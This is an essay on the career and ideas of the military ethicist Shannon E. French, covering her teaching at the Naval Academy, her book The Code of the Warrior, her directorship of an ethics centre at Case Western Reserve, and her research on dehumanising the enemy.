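# Shannon E. French: a career in military ethics, from the US Naval Academy to Case Western Reserve University

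## Who Shannon French is, and the training in philosophy

Shannon E. French is an American philosopher who works on military ethics, the branch of applied ethics concerned with what members of armed forces must and must not do, and what their societies owe them. From 1997 to 2008 she taught future officers at the United States Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, where she wrote *The Code of the Warrior* (2003). Since 2008 she has been on the faculty of Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio, and she has recently written a good deal about artificial intelligence in war.

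French is professor of philosophy at Case Western Reserve, with a secondary appointment as professor of law, and directs the university's master's programme in military ethics. For 17 years she was the university's Inamori Professor in Ethics and director of its ethics centre, the Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence, but she no longer holds either title. According to her faculty page, Case Western Reserve University's *Shannon French*, she chose to step down at the end of 2025. Some other pages still list her as director, including Weatherhead School's *Shannon French*, from the university's business school; PRIO's *Shannon E. French*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo; and Simons Center's *Shannon French*, from a centre for ethical leadership where she is a senior research fellow.

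The sources also differ on when French held the visiting chair in ethics named after General Hugh Shelton, at the foundation that supports the US Army's Command and General Staff College. The faculty page lists her term as 2010 to 2017. French's *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to late 2020, lists the chair as starting in 2017 and ongoing. A second university profile, Case Western Reserve University's *Shannon E. French, PhD*, includes it among her external appointments without dates. The curriculum vitae is probably more reliable, since French compiled it while she held the post.

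That second profile also lists the courses French teaches: War and Morality, Ethics, and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies. Outside the university, she advises two American research organisations, the Institute for Defense Analyses and the RAND Corporation, on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI). In this work she reviews research projects for such problems while they are under way.

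### Five ideas

Case Western Reserve University's *Military Ethics* describes the field as covering the conduct of war, the decision to use force, and the moral psychology and care of service members and veterans. French gave an example of the care question in a 2007 interview with Veterans Radio, an American show for former service members. Armed forces know that civilians need training before they go to war, but have been slower to see that people fresh from combat cannot simply resume civilian life. French praised the Marine Corps for starting a programme to manage this transition. Whether a military owes its people such a programme is a question of military ethics.

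The just war tradition is the body of thought on when a state may go to war and how it may fight. It treats these as separate questions, so a state with every right to go to war can still fight wrongly. French's remark about the Second World War in the same interview illustrates this. She said that Americans tend to remember it as the good war, even though carpet bombing and a nuclear weapon killed large numbers of civilians.

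Such bombing violates the principle of distinction, the rule that fighters must tell combatants from noncombatants and may target only combatants. Following the rule can put troops in more danger. French gave the example of Iraq, where American troops accepted that danger by firing warning shots and trying to establish whether a target was legitimate before they attacked it. She granted that they made mistakes, some of which the enemy had tried to cause, but she thought an honest attempt that sometimes fails was vastly better than no attempt.

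Philosophers disagree about what makes a rule like this binding, and three kinds of theory dominate the debate. According to duty-based theories, some acts are wrong whatever good they might do. According to consequence-based theories, such as utilitarianism, the most familiar, whether an act is right depends on its results. Virtue ethics starts from character traits formed by habit, and covers what a person of good character would do and how people develop that character.

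Different ethical theories give different reasons why a sentry should not sleep on watch. On a duty-based theory, the sentry has accepted an obligation and must keep it even on a night when no enemy comes. On a consequence-based theory, sleeping is wrong because it puts the people asleep in the camp at risk. A virtue ethicist asks what sort of person nods off while others depend on them. French's students at the Naval Academy encountered a Roman version of this case, in which legionaries stoned to death a comrade who had slept on duty. She told Veterans Radio that the students came away asking whom they would want watching their own backs and what kind of character produces that trust, which are questions a virtue ethicist would ask.

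Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes to be wrong. The clearest case is a soldier who decides to stop distinguishing combatants from civilians and later has to live with it. French insisted that soldiers can also suffer severe trauma when they did everything they should have done to check a target but killed civilians anyway, because the enemy tricked them or they had no way of knowing. Having a code to follow does not prevent this trauma, but she thought the burden was far worse for those who had never tried to follow one.

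In that interview French spoke of post-traumatic stress. Her terms have changed over the years. Two of her papers from 2004 have "moral damage" in their titles, and a 2018 chapter she wrote with Anthony Jack has "moral injury", but her underlying concern seems much the same throughout.

### Trinity, Brown and Belmont

French earned a bachelor's degree from Trinity University in San Antonio, Texas, in 1990, with majors in philosophy and classical studies and a minor in history. According to her Weatherhead School profile, USA Today named her one of the 20 best college students in the country that year. In 1988 and 1989 she had worked for the San Antonio Museum Association on a lecture series and exhibition called "Ancient Myths/Modern Masks".

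From Trinity she went to Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, for graduate work in philosophy. Between 1990 and 1993 she helped to teach courses there on moral problems, existentialism, scepticism, and freedom, responsibility and punishment. She also taught elsewhere, including summer courses in Texas on business ethics and on ethical issues in chemical research. So she taught applied ethics early in her career, although it concerned companies and laboratories rather than the military.

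French received her doctorate from Brown in 1997 for a dissertation called "The Problem of Motivating Ethical Behavior". Dan Brock, a philosopher known for his work on medical ethics, advised her, and Felicia Nimue Ackerman and Ernest Sosa made up the committee. Sosa, whose main subject is the theory of knowledge, had replaced Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher and classicist who has written at length on Greek ethics. Nussbaum left Brown before French had finished. The two met again professionally in October 2015, when French moderated a symposium in Cleveland on Nussbaum's philosophy.

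The problem in the dissertation's title is an old one. People usually feel some pull towards doing what they judge to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* treats this pull as the basic phenomenon to explain, while noting that people do not always behave as they think they ought. The difficulty is to explain why a judgment, which seems to be a belief about how things stand, should move anyone to act. My belief that the bus leaves at nine, for example, will not get me out of the house unless I also want to catch it.

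Someone who finds a wallet might say that the right thing is to return it, then walk off with the money. The finder may not have meant it, or may have meant it and felt some pull to return the wallet, but wanted the money more. The finder may also have meant it and felt no pull. Philosophers call this last person an amoralist, and much of the debate about moral motivation is over whether such a person could exist. Reed (2023), in *Anscombe, Obligation and Moral Motivation*, describes the two sides. Internalists believe that motivation necessarily accompanies a moral judgment, so a finder who feels no pull has not really judged that the wallet should be returned. Externalists deny this necessary connection and appeal to the intuition that an amoralist is possible.

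Internalists have to explain why moral judgments can look so much like ordinary beliefs, which do not seem to motivate anyone by themselves. Externalists think the motive comes from something else, such as sympathy, fear of disgrace, or a wish to be a decent person, so they have to explain why moral judgments motivate people as regularly as they do.

The problem also bears on the choice between ethical theories. *Making Sense of the Sense of Duty* (2003), a dissertation from the University of North Carolina, reports that critics often fault utilitarian and duty-based theories for lacking a convincing moral psychology, and then offers a defence. A theory can specify exactly what people must do without doing much to explain why they would care. Virtue ethics seems better able to explain this, since on Aristotle's picture a good upbringing trains a person's desires along with their judgment.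 But people who missed that upbringing may have no reason to do what the theory requires.

"Motivating ethical behavior" in the title could also have a more practical meaning, the work parents, teachers and commanders do with people who already know what is right. French lists moral psychology and moral education among her specialities, and either reading would suit them. Her curriculum vitae gives the title and the committee but not the position she defended, so placing her in the internalist or the externalist camp would be guesswork.

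French wrote part of the dissertation while working full-time at Belmont University in Nashville, Tennessee, where she was a non-tenure-track assistant professor from 1994 to 1997. She taught introduction to philosophy, logic, ethics, business ethics, American philosophy, ancient and medieval philosophy, a course on responsibility, and a senior seminar. On 17 October 1995 she gave a talk at Belmont under the dissertation's title. Her other talks from those years were about peer tutoring, the truth of fiction, and ethics in George Bernard Shaw's comedies. In 1996 and 1997 she also worked as a guide and told Greek myths at Nashville's Parthenon, a museum in a full-size replica of the temple in Athens.

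### From ethical theory to military ethics

None of the courses, talks or jobs that French lists from before the Naval Academy is about war. The academy hired her in 1997, the year she received her doctorate, and her listed work on military subjects begins only then. This suggests that the job led her to the subject, though the list can't show whether she was already interested in it when she applied.

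French has spoken publicly about how she entered military ethics, in a March 2009 talk to a student society at Case Western Reserve called "Becoming a Military Ethicist" and on the podcast The Voices of War, where it is the first topic listed. Her fullest written remarks are in a university news story, *Professor Shannon French's work honored at United States Naval Academy* (Bartel, 2022), and they explain why she has stayed in the field more than how she entered it. She is concerned about the burden on people whom a country orders to take lives, but "only certain lives, in certain ways, at certain times". She told Bartel that citizens should not ask this of anyone without trying to understand what it involves and what they owe in return. She also said that the field deals with what matters most to human beings, and with how they can keep their humanity in the worst circumstances. She made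 these remarks 25 years into the work, at an event in her honour, and they may not describe what drew her to Annapolis as a new graduate.

French's training in philosophy is easier to see in her work. When Veterans Radio asked where codes of war come from, she turned to Homer's *Iliad*. Hector, the Trojan champion, loves his wife and baby son and is as vicious a killer as anyone on the field. He has to kill without losing the ability to go home and be a loving husband and father. French said that warriors in every period have struggled with the same difficulty, and that she had enjoyed the research because she found so much in common between distant cultures.

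The question about motivation also came up in that interview, although French did not connect it with her dissertation. She argued that treaties on the conduct of war work like contracts between nations. A soldier may know exactly what a treaty forbids and still reason that, because the enemy has broken it, nobody need keep it. The warrior's code, her term for the shared standards of restraint that separate a warrior from a murderer, is supposed to supply a motive that lasts even when the enemy breaks the rules. She said the code comes from the fighters and rests on what they themselves consider honourable. Whatever the enemy does, soldiers who hold to it still have a reason for restraint, which is that they do not want to look back and see themselves as murderers.

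## Teaching ethics at the US Naval Academy, 1997 to 2008

When French arrived in Annapolis in 1997, the Naval Academy was still recovering from a cheating scandal. In December 1992, midshipmen, as the academy calls its students, had cheated in electrical engineering. Bray writes in *What I Have Learned Teaching Ethics to Midshipmen* that investigators eventually implicated 133 of them, about 15 per cent of the class, and that the academy expelled nearly 30. Religion News Service (1997) gave the number implicated as 125 and listed sexual harassment, drug use and hazing among the academy's other recent scandals.

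Bray, a retired Navy captain who teaches ethics at the academy, traces its compulsory ethics course to the cheating. In 1997 the course, NE203, was called Moral Reasoning for Naval Leaders, and every second-year student took it. Philosophers and officers shared the teaching. Nancy Sherman, a Georgetown University philosopher who held a newly endowed chair in ethics, lectured on Mondays, and senior officers led case discussions on Wednesdays and Fridays. Sherman also taught the officers, and the Religion News Service reporter saw her teaching Kant to five of them.

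The department's chairman, Captain Clemente, explained in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Why We Teach Leadership and Ethics at the Naval Academy* (2000) that civilian philosophers supplied the theory and officers translated it into practice. The academy therefore had a new need for philosophers in the 1990s, which is probably why it hired French, judging by the dates and the fact that she taught the course.

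Clemente also wrote that avoiding crime only for fear of punishment was not enough and that the department wanted leaders who had internalised its values. This is close to the problem in the title of French's dissertation, how to motivate ethical behaviour, but the academy needed an answer it could use in a class of second-year students.

It is hard to say whether the course works. Bray knows of no study that tracks how its graduates behave in combat, and doubts that anyone could produce one soon. In December 2021 another cheating scandal, this time in physics, implicated 105 second-year midshipmen, about half of whom were taking the ethics course. Bray doesn't count this against the course, since students should already know not to cheat and it is meant to prepare them for harder decisions.

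French started as an assistant professor and won the academy's Apgar Award for Excellence in Teaching in 2000. She coordinated NE203 in 2001 and 2002, headed the ethics section from 2002 to 2004, and became an associate professor with tenure in 2003. From 2006 until she left in 2008, she was associate chair of the division of leadership, ethics and law. She helped train the senior officers who led the NE203 discussions. In 2004 and 2006, she and her colleagues obtained Defense Department money for seminars for Navy and Marine Corps chaplains on bases around the world.

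### The Code of the Warrior as a course

French is better known for an elective, The Code of the Warrior. Bartel reports that it had its 25th anniversary in 2022, so French must have created it in or near her first year. The course came before her scholarship on military ethics, since the earliest writing of her own that she lists on the subject is from 2000.

According to the U.S. Naval Academy's catalogue, students compare the ancient Greeks, Vikings, Romans, Celts, medieval knights, African and Native American warriors, Chinese warrior monks, Japanese samurai and twentieth-century warriors. They ask why and how each group fought, and what brought its members honour or shame. They then use what they have learned to create an ideal code for warriors today.

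French told Veterans Radio in 2007 that the course would not work unless she could bring in people who had seen combat. One visitor, a fighter pilot who had flown over Afghanistan, showed the class a video of explosions, and the midshipmen cheered as they would at a film. He then slowed down a stretch of infrared footage and asked what the small objects were. A student eventually said they were people. The pilot asked why one of them was so much hotter than the others and moving so erratically, and after a pause someone worked out that the person was on fire. The pilot told them that he had caused this and had to live with it. French said he was objecting to pretending that the people on the screen were blips, not to fighting.

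In the same interview French said that the most pervasive problem among her students was moral relativism. They were reluctant to judge anyone, including themselves, and she thought this reluctance had grown during her years at the academy. She used her course to counter it. The course covered nine or ten cultures that disagreed about nearly everything, and she wanted students to see that each still forbade its warriors to commit certain acts.

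Joseph Thomas taught the course for several years after French, and by autumn 2018 Commander Andrew Ledford, a Navy SEAL, was leading a team of instructors that included other combat veterans. *The Code of the Warrior*, a 2019 magazine article from the U.S. Naval Academy Alumni Association, describes seven two-week modules, on the Sioux, Zulu, samurai, Roman legion, Shaolin monks, Greeks and Knights Templar. Each covers a culture's history, how it made its warriors, their code, and what happened to those who broke it. For the Sioux module, midshipmen had a week to tap a partner on the shoulder with an unsharpened pencil without the partner noticing. The exercise imitates counting coup, in which a Sioux warrior showed superiority by touching an enemy. Ledford also had students match the cultures to the branches of the service they hoped to join. This seems somewhat different from drawing moral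 lines, although one instructor, Brad Snyder, did ask the class about an American sergeant who had murdered 16 Afghan civilians.

In October 2022 the academy honoured French at a symposium for the course's 25th anniversary. According to Bartel, hundreds of future officers have taken the course. French said that nothing made her prouder than knowing that her work had helped people to survive combat mentally and morally. Veterans have told her this for years, and their testimony deserves some weight, but Bray's point about the core course applies here too, since nobody can say how the same officers would have fared without French's course.

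### Why a warrior needs a code

French used the first day of the course to set up the argument of her book. She gave students five words, "murderer", "killer", "fighter", "victor" and "conqueror", and asked whether any was a perfect synonym for "warrior". In *The Warrior's Code*, French (2001) reports that students consistently rejected all five. One wrote that warriors lose too, and that the people who win "aren't always what a warrior should be".

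"Murderer" provoked the strongest reactions, as French intended. The students rejected the word because, they said, a murderer kills the innocent or defenceless, acts from hatred, enjoys killing, or has no worthy cause. These reasons can conflict. For example, a soldier who hates and kills an enemy rifleman who is shooting at him is a murderer if the test is hatred, but not if it is the victim's innocence. French's own account depends mostly on whom a fighter kills and how, though she also thinks that hatred and pleasure in killing endanger the person who feels them.

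French starts from the fact that every society condemns murder, however it defines the word. She cites the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people formed societies partly because they feared being murdered by one another. Yet a society at war asks some of its members to kill. A warrior's code sets limits on that killing. Those who kill outside the limits become indistinguishable from murderers, and the society that sent them will condemn them.

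In a 2004 lecture to cadets at the US Air Force Academy, reprinted as *The Code of the Warrior* (2017), French asked why fighters should accept limits that might make them lose the battle. The most obvious reason is to protect innocent people. Another is reciprocity, the hope that an enemy will treat our prisoners well if we treat theirs well. Restraint also makes it easier to negotiate a peace, and it keeps the good opinion of other countries and of voters at home. French finds most of these reasons too conditional. Reciprocity lapses once the enemy breaks the rules, a weakness she also found in treaties. A government that worries about public opinion can cover up what its soldiers do.

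The reason she finds most compelling is the harm that fighters do to themselves when they abandon restraint. She relies on Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated American veterans of the Vietnam War and concluded that the worst cases of post-traumatic stress came from experiences that involved a betrayal of "what's right" as well as violence. She also cites Dave Grossman, an army officer who interviewed Vietnam veterans. In his interviews, those who had kept some respect for the Vietnamese seemed to be leading happy and productive lives, while those who still thought of them as less than animals could not leave the war behind.

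This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from interviews and therapy sessions. Respect for the enemy may have helped the first group recover, but men who recovered for other reasons may also have found it easier to respect their old enemies. French's conclusion holds only if the first explanation is at least partly right.

It is also uncomfortable to make the killer's welfare the main reason not to kill civilians, because the civilians' own claim not to be killed looks like a better reason and does not depend on what the enemy does. But French's argument is best read as the one about motive that she gave on the radio, since a soldier who has just lost a friend may not care about the rights of the people in the next village. In the revised last chapter of her book, posted online as *The Warrior's Code Today* (2023), French says that a code restrains warriors for their own good "as much as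 for the good of others". The publisher's description of the third edition of *The Code of the Warrior* makes the stronger claim that restraint is primarily for the benefit of those doing the fighting.

### Achilles, and a pilot in a parachute

French's main literary example is Achilles, the greatest Greek fighter in Homer's *Iliad*. After Hector kills Achilles' friend Patroclus, Achilles' code requires vengeance, so he does nothing shameful by its standards when he kills Hector. But then he drags the body behind his chariot around Patroclus' tomb, and the god Apollo complains that he has lost all pity and shame. French sees this as damage to Achilles as a warrior, because he loses his own honour when he can no longer honour his enemy.

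The example also helps with a difficulty in the argument from self-protection, which is that a code might seem to do nothing for people who commit atrocities and feel fine afterwards. French would reply that these people are the most damaged of all, because a warrior who can still feel shame has kept some of his humanity. This reply makes the argument harder to refute, but also less of a psychological claim. If both the tormented veteran and the contented one are damaged, the damage must include having become a bad person, as a virtue ethicist would say, and not just suffering.

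A story from the Second World War, which French tells in the book, shows how easily a decent fighter can do wrong. An American fighter pilot described it to French's father in 1989. Three German aircraft attacked the pilot's group, and his comrade Jimmy Craig bailed out. A German pilot took aim at Craig as he hung in his parachute and shot him dead. The American chased the German until he bailed out too, watched him float down, and shot him dead. When French's father asked how it had felt, the man first said it had felt good, then admitted that he had cried. The memory had haunted him for more than forty years.

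The American did nothing wrong on the reciprocity view, since the German had already broken the rule, but that did not spare him. French concludes that it is easiest to remain a warrior when fighting other warriors, and that a code matters most against an enemy who has none. So she warns military trainers never to let troops connect their own code with how the enemy behaves. As she told Veterans Radio, "you can't put your morality in the hands of your enemy." If the code forbids desecrating the dead, a US Marine may not urinate on a Taliban fighter's corpse, whatever the Taliban do to dead Marines.

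One of her students, Ben Hobbs, asked whether someone who had crossed the line could become a warrior again. French thought it depended on what the person did next. Someone who decides that codes were always naive may find it hard to stop, while someone who condemns the act may be able to recover a sense of honour. The pilot who cried seems to be the second kind of person.

### Terrorists as murderers

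On the morning of 11 September 2001, French was in a crowded wardroom with her Code of the Warrior students, watching the attacks on New York and Washington. She has written that part of her wanted only "ugly vengeance". By February 2002 she was giving talks called "Are Terrorists Warriors?", and she answered that question in a 2003 chapter titled "Murderers, Not Warriors".

In the semester after the attacks, French had each midshipman in a more advanced seminar, Knowing Your Enemy, write an essay on "Why I am different than a terrorist". The students called this creepy. They then exchanged essays, and each wrote a reply from a terrorist's point of view. French wanted them to see that terrorists usually believe they are warriors, and that people can learn to treat their own revulsion at killing civilians as a weakness that duty requires them to overcome. She hoped that students who understood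 how others had come to kill civilians would be less likely to do it themselves.

French bases the distinction on how people fight, not on whose cause is just. She thinks that many ordinary German soldiers in the Second World War were warriors, although they fought for a terrible regime, and that many members of the SS, if not all, were not. In her view, people who refuse all rules of war, especially those who deliberately target noncombatants, lose the right to be called warriors.

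Armies that follow the rules kill civilians too, so French needs a way to separate these deaths from murder. She uses the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas's doctrine of double effect. An act with a foreseen bad effect is permitted if the act itself is good or neutral, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, the agent aims only at the good effect, and the good effect is at least as important as the bad. In her example, a police officer shoots at a man who is carrying a bomb onto a school bus and accidentally kills a boy who has stepped between them. The boy's death does nothing to save the other children, so the officer did not use him as a means. But the hijackers of 11 September used planes full of passengers as weapons. French argues that using the passengers this way would have been wrong even if all the targets had been military and the hijackers' aims defensible.

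### Reviews and objections

The first edition came out in 2003 with a foreword by Senator John McCain, a former Navy pilot and prisoner of war. In its review, *The Code of the Warrior* (2003), Publishers Weekly called the book "dense, absorbing and valuable". A blogger, Lorenzo, found it "workmanlike and enjoyable", but thought that parts of it read sadly after the revelations of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. According to Lorenzo's summary, Felicia Ackerman, who had sat on French's dissertation committee, wrote the chapter on Malory's tales of King Arthur.

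Alan Gropman, a professor at the National Defense University, made the most serious criticism of the book in The Washington Times (2003). He liked its survey of warrior codes but called its distinction between warriors and terrorists "Manichean", meaning too neatly divided into good and evil. He thought the distinction raised more questions than it answered about how strong countries have used aircraft, missiles and artillery, from the Second World War to the wars in the Persian Gulf.

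Double effect answers part of this. A bomb that hits a munitions factory and also kills people nearby may pass the test if the factory is important enough. Bombing a city to break its people's will does not pass, because the deaths are then the means. French's remarks about carpet bombing show that she is aware of the problem, and the revised last chapter describes some targeting as careless enough to count as "immoral negligence", though negligence is a milder charge than murder.

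One of French's own stories shows the problem. A veteran she calls Dan told her he had commanded a fighter squadron over Tokyo near the end of the war. One of his pilots disobeyed orders and machine-gunned civilians crowding onto trains to escape the city. Nobody in the squadron would speak to him afterwards, and when he died in action two days later they were glad. French presents this as an example of warriors enforcing their own code, and it is a good one. But in March 1945 American bombers had burned much of Tokyo under orders, killing tens of thousands of civilians. If the pilot was a murderer, it is hard to see why the planners of the fire raids were not. French's principles seem to imply that they were, and I think Gropman was right that the book gives this too little attention.

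Another objection is that historical codes often protected only people of the fighter's own kind. French herself provides much of the evidence: the Romans responded to Celtic and Germanic tribesmen with "unspeakable brutality", white settlers attempted genocide against Native Americans, and the Japanese terrorised their Asian neighbours. She presents these cases as warnings about what happens when an army meets an enemy with different values, but they also suggest that a code that comes from the fighters themselves may not cover outsiders. A midshipman in the 2018 class, John Conley, went further and blamed Japan's obsession with the samurai code for the national attitude that led to the Second World War.

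French replies that modern warriors should choose what to keep from the old codes. American troops, for instance, should revive only those traditions that fit the Constitution they have sworn to defend. They can admire a Round Table knight's courage and mercy without adopting his views on serfs, women or infidels. This is sensible, but it means that the limits on warriors' conduct come from constitutional values and the just war tradition, not from the old codes. The stories of knights and samurai supply the pride that makes people want to respect those limits.

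That pride is also why the word "warrior" worries people. French mentions educators, politicians and journalists who fear that it will turn young officers into "Rambo-like brutes". One could also object that "soldier" or "sailor" better describes someone who serves a democracy under its laws, since "warrior" suggests a separate caste with its own idea of honour. French's 2001 paper lends this objection some support, because in it she complained that the academies discouraged midshipmen from seeing themselves as an elite and had softened rites of passage too much for fear of hazing. She thought officers could feel elite and still respect civilians, and that they needed to know the difference between a warrior and a bureaucrat.

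She has since become more relaxed about the word "warrior". At the time of the 2022 symposium, she told Bartel that one could equally say "warfighter" or "combatant", because "the word 'warrior' isn't what matters". She also said that the divide between civilians and the military needs to narrow. Her argument about restraint still works with these other words, but her appeal to identity may not, since few people aspire to be a combatant.

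### The 2017 and 2025 editions

French published a revised and expanded second edition in 2017. It adds a chapter on the Islamic warrior code, which she uses to argue that Osama bin Laden stood far outside the tradition he claimed to defend. The first edition ended with a discussion of whether terrorists are warriors. In the revised last chapter, French keeps that material, extends it to the Islamic State, and says the world does not need new ethics of war, even for drones and autonomous weapons. She also condemns torture, extraordinary rendition and indefinite detention at Guantanamo, which in her view betrayed American values, helped the enemy recruit, and did not demonstrably make anyone safer.

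Bloomsbury published the third edition in 2025. It has 360 pages, about a third more than the first. French updated the opening and closing chapters again and added a chapter on the Zulu chief Shaka. Midshipmen in Annapolis were already studying the Zulu in 2018.

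## Case Western Reserve University, the ethics centre and the journals

In September 2008 French moved to Cleveland to direct the Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence at Case Western Reserve University. Nearly all her students in Annapolis had been future officers, but the centre serves a civilian university with schools of medicine, law, engineering and management, and also holds events for the public.

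### The Inamori Center and its prize

Kazuo Inamori (1932–2022) founded Kyocera, a Japanese manufacturer of ceramics and electronics. His $10 million gift helped to found the centre, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence*. The university gives the date as 2006, while the Inamori Foundation's *Inamori Ethics Prize* gives 2005. The foundation wants the centre to promote a new ethics led by "a sense of conscience shared by all humankind". This probably suited French, who had spent a decade in Annapolis looking for limits on violence that very different cultures had in common.

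The centre gives the Inamori Ethics Prize, usually every year, to someone whose ethical leadership has improved people's lives. French chaired the committee that researched candidates and chose the winner. The Inamori Center (2024) requires candidates to be alive and able to travel to Cleveland, where the winner gives a public lecture and takes part in a symposium. The prize comes with $35,000 for the winner's work.

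The Inamori Center's *Inamori Ethics Prize Recipients* lists 16 winners between 2008 and 2025, few of whom worked on war. Denis Mukwege, who won in 2014, came close to French's own subject, as he founded a hospital in Bukavu and treats women raped by armed rebels. So did Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi, the first woman to serve as president of the International Criminal Court. The committee also chose the founder of the clothing company Patagonia, and the actor LeVar Burton for his work on children's literacy and AIDS research. When Martha Nussbaum won in 2015, French moderated the symposium on Nussbaum's philosophy held for the occasion.

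The 2024 winner, the infectious disease expert Anthony Fauci, missed the ceremony because he was recovering from West Nile virus. French and her associate director, Beth Trecasa, gave him the medal the following year, according to the Inamori Center (2025).

French also founded a student group, the Global Ethical Leaders Society, and taught its members workshops on subjects such as Stoic ethics. In 2024 and 2025 its members discussed lying, landlords, gene editing and whether parents may conceive a child to be a donor for a sick sibling. Four students went to the Naval Academy's leadership conference in January 2025. The centre ran lectures and panels for the public, including an International Peace and War Summit in 2010 and a year of conversations about justice in 2020 and 2021.

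Much of French's other teaching in Cleveland applied a military idea to civilian professions: command climate, the ethical atmosphere that leaders create in a unit or organisation. French lists talks on it to second-year medical students, doctors at the Cleveland Clinic, the ethics committee of a children's hospital and the board of a company that makes welding equipment. The comparison is reasonable because hospitals and companies also have hierarchies in which junior people may see something wrong and keep quiet. It has limits, though, because a private can't simply resign over a bad climate as a nurse can.

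### A master's degree for soldiers and civilians

French could focus more on military ethics in the master's degree she designed. The university approved it in January 2017 and described it as the country's first graduate programme in the field. The first students began in autumn 2017, as the university's *CWRU launches new M.A. in Military Ethics program* confirms, although Robison's *The Ethical Frontlines* dates the launch to 2018.

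The philosophy department runs the degree. Case Western Reserve University's *Nation's first graduate degree in military ethics is launched* (2017) lists its partners as the law school, the Inamori Center, and the departments of art history, classics, political science and religious studies. Students need 30 credit hours, which usually take a year or two. Required courses cover ethical theory, war and morality, state violence, and the military profession and international law. Students also choose at least four electives, which range from counterterrorism law to Greek tragedy, and finish with a project that combines academic research and fieldwork. The project need not be a thesis, so a student who wants to teach can design an ethics course for an army instead.

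In *Rules of Engagement*, an interview with the university magazine *Think*, French defended this breadth, arguing that many areas of human life require an understanding of armed conflict. She also described one problem students face in applying the just war principle of proportionality. Someone who throws a pebble at you does not deserve to be shot, but it is much harder to say whether a country may answer a computer virus with a missile.

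The students are serving soldiers, veterans, law students and other civilians. Since autumn 2023 they have also included US Army chaplains, who advise commanders on ethics and train troops as well as leading worship. One chaplain, Joel Giese, told Robison that lawyers often establish that the army can use a tactic, and that the degree gives the ethicist a say in whether it should. When Case Western Reserve University announced the arrangement in *U.S. military chaplains to study in CWRU's military ethics master's program* (2022), five chaplains were applying and French expected similar or greater numbers every year. Two joined in autumn 2024, fewer than she had hoped for, but each chaplain can reach many soldiers. After graduating, that year's chaplains went to teach ethics and leadership at Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Novosel in Alabama.

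French thinks soldiers and civilians should study these questions together. Civilians who never meet anyone in uniform can come to see the military as an "unknown other", although in her view they share responsibility for what it does in their name. Her co-director Jessica Wolfendale says soldiers also benefit, because they hear views from outside their profession.

Robison interviewed students with different backgrounds. Tyler O'Neal had worked as an analyst on a covert American drone programme and did not regret it, though he had sometimes wondered whether the strikes did enough good to justify the killing. Sarah Wu, who was taking the degree alongside her undergraduate studies, said that classmates who had served helped her understand the dilemmas combatants face. Both probably learned something, but civilians who sign up for a degree in military ethics are already unusually curious about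 soldiers, so the programme can do little directly to reach the much larger number who are not. French claims only that such programmes are part of the answer.

### Dehumanising the enemy

One question in the master's programme is how soldiers can keep to limits under the stress of combat. French had been working on it with Anthony Jack, a colleague at Case Western Reserve whose research covers philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. They presented their ideas at a military ethics conference in England in 2012. In the chapter that followed, *Dehumanizing the Enemy* (2015), they asked how an army can teach people to kill without losing control of whom, when and how they kill.

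They begin with evidence that people can be both too willing and too reluctant to do harm. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, about two-thirds of participants kept giving a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks because an apparent scientist told them to. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that murdered Jewish civilians during the Second World War. Its members could ask to be excused, and some did, but the largest group did whatever they were told. Browning thought authority alone could not explain this, and that years of propaganda against Jews had also made it possible.

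Brigadier General S.L.A. Marshall concluded that only 15 to 20 per cent of American soldiers in the Second World War had tried to shoot to kill. French and Jack acknowledge that other researchers have challenged his methods, but they think his general conclusion still has good support. They infer that most soldiers need some psychological distance from the enemy to be able to fight, and ask which kind of distance does the least damage.

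Their answer depends on two large networks in the brain. People use one for analysis, focused attention and planning movements, and the other for understanding what someone else is experiencing. Brain scans by Jack and other researchers suggest that activating either network tends to suppress the other. A healthy brain switches between them constantly, and after a task that relies heavily on one, it tends to swing further towards the other. So a soldier can be both analytic and empathetic over the course of a day but will find it hard to be both at once.

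French and Jack then distinguish two kinds of dehumanisation. Soldiers objectify people when they treat them as things, for example as "targets" to "neutralise". Animalistic dehumanisation treats people as vermin or monsters, as Nazi propaganda did with Jews. In a further study, Jack and his colleagues scanned volunteers while showing them short depictions of people, such as a thirsty runner kneeling to drink from a puddle, or a girl who is anxious about an exam but refuses to cheat. The two networks responded differently depending on how the person appeared. From this work French and Jack derive four ways of seeing another person:

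| The other person is seen as | Analytic network | Empathetic network |
|---|---|---|
| An object | Barely engaged | Barely engaged |
| A biological machine, as a doctor might see a patient | Engaged | Not engaged |
| Someone with a point of view | Not engaged | Engaged |
| An animal or monster | Engaged | Engaged |

Seeing an enemy as an animal is the most demanding of these, because it uses both networks at once. The soldier recognises that the enemy has beliefs and can suffer, but doesn't care about the suffering, or even enjoys it. French and Jack think that people who stay in this state for long may put their mental health at risk. Objectifying the enemy leaves the soldier's mind free to concentrate on fighting. French and Jack therefore recommend that armies train troops to objectify enemy fighters during combat, and to see them as human again as soon as they are wounded or captured.

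In the chapter, French and Jack say that it is better to see enemies as blips than as beasts. This seems to conflict with French's teaching in Annapolis, where she had praised a pilot for making midshipmen see that the blips on his screen were people. The two positions are compatible if seeing enemies as blips is temporary, and French and Jack insist that it must be. They write that only a psychopath can permanently avoid looking back on a killing with empathy. The pilot had presumably needed some emotional distance to fly his mission, and afterwards he faced what he had done.

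French and Jack also reject a suggestion by Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who had lectured on the Naval Academy's core ethics course, that troops could build empathy by imagining themselves in their enemies' place. They reply that feeling for a person while deliberately hurting them is the mindset of an abuser. This is a strong objection to empathising during a firefight, but a weaker one to doing so in a classroom or after a battle. Their own plan to "re-humanise" the enemy needs something very like Sherman's exercise.

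The neuroscience supports less of the argument than it may appear to. The study with the runner was still under review when the chapter came out, and it tested ordinary volunteers, not soldiers under fire. French and Jack admit that researchers have not yet established a direct link between dehumanising others and post-traumatic stress. Their main analogy also doesn't quite fit. They compare the soldier to a surgeon, who must stop thinking about the patient's feelings to cut, but by their own account doctors see patients as biological machines, which takes analytic effort. For soldiers they recommend indifference, which takes almost no effort and may therefore be harder to confine to the right people.

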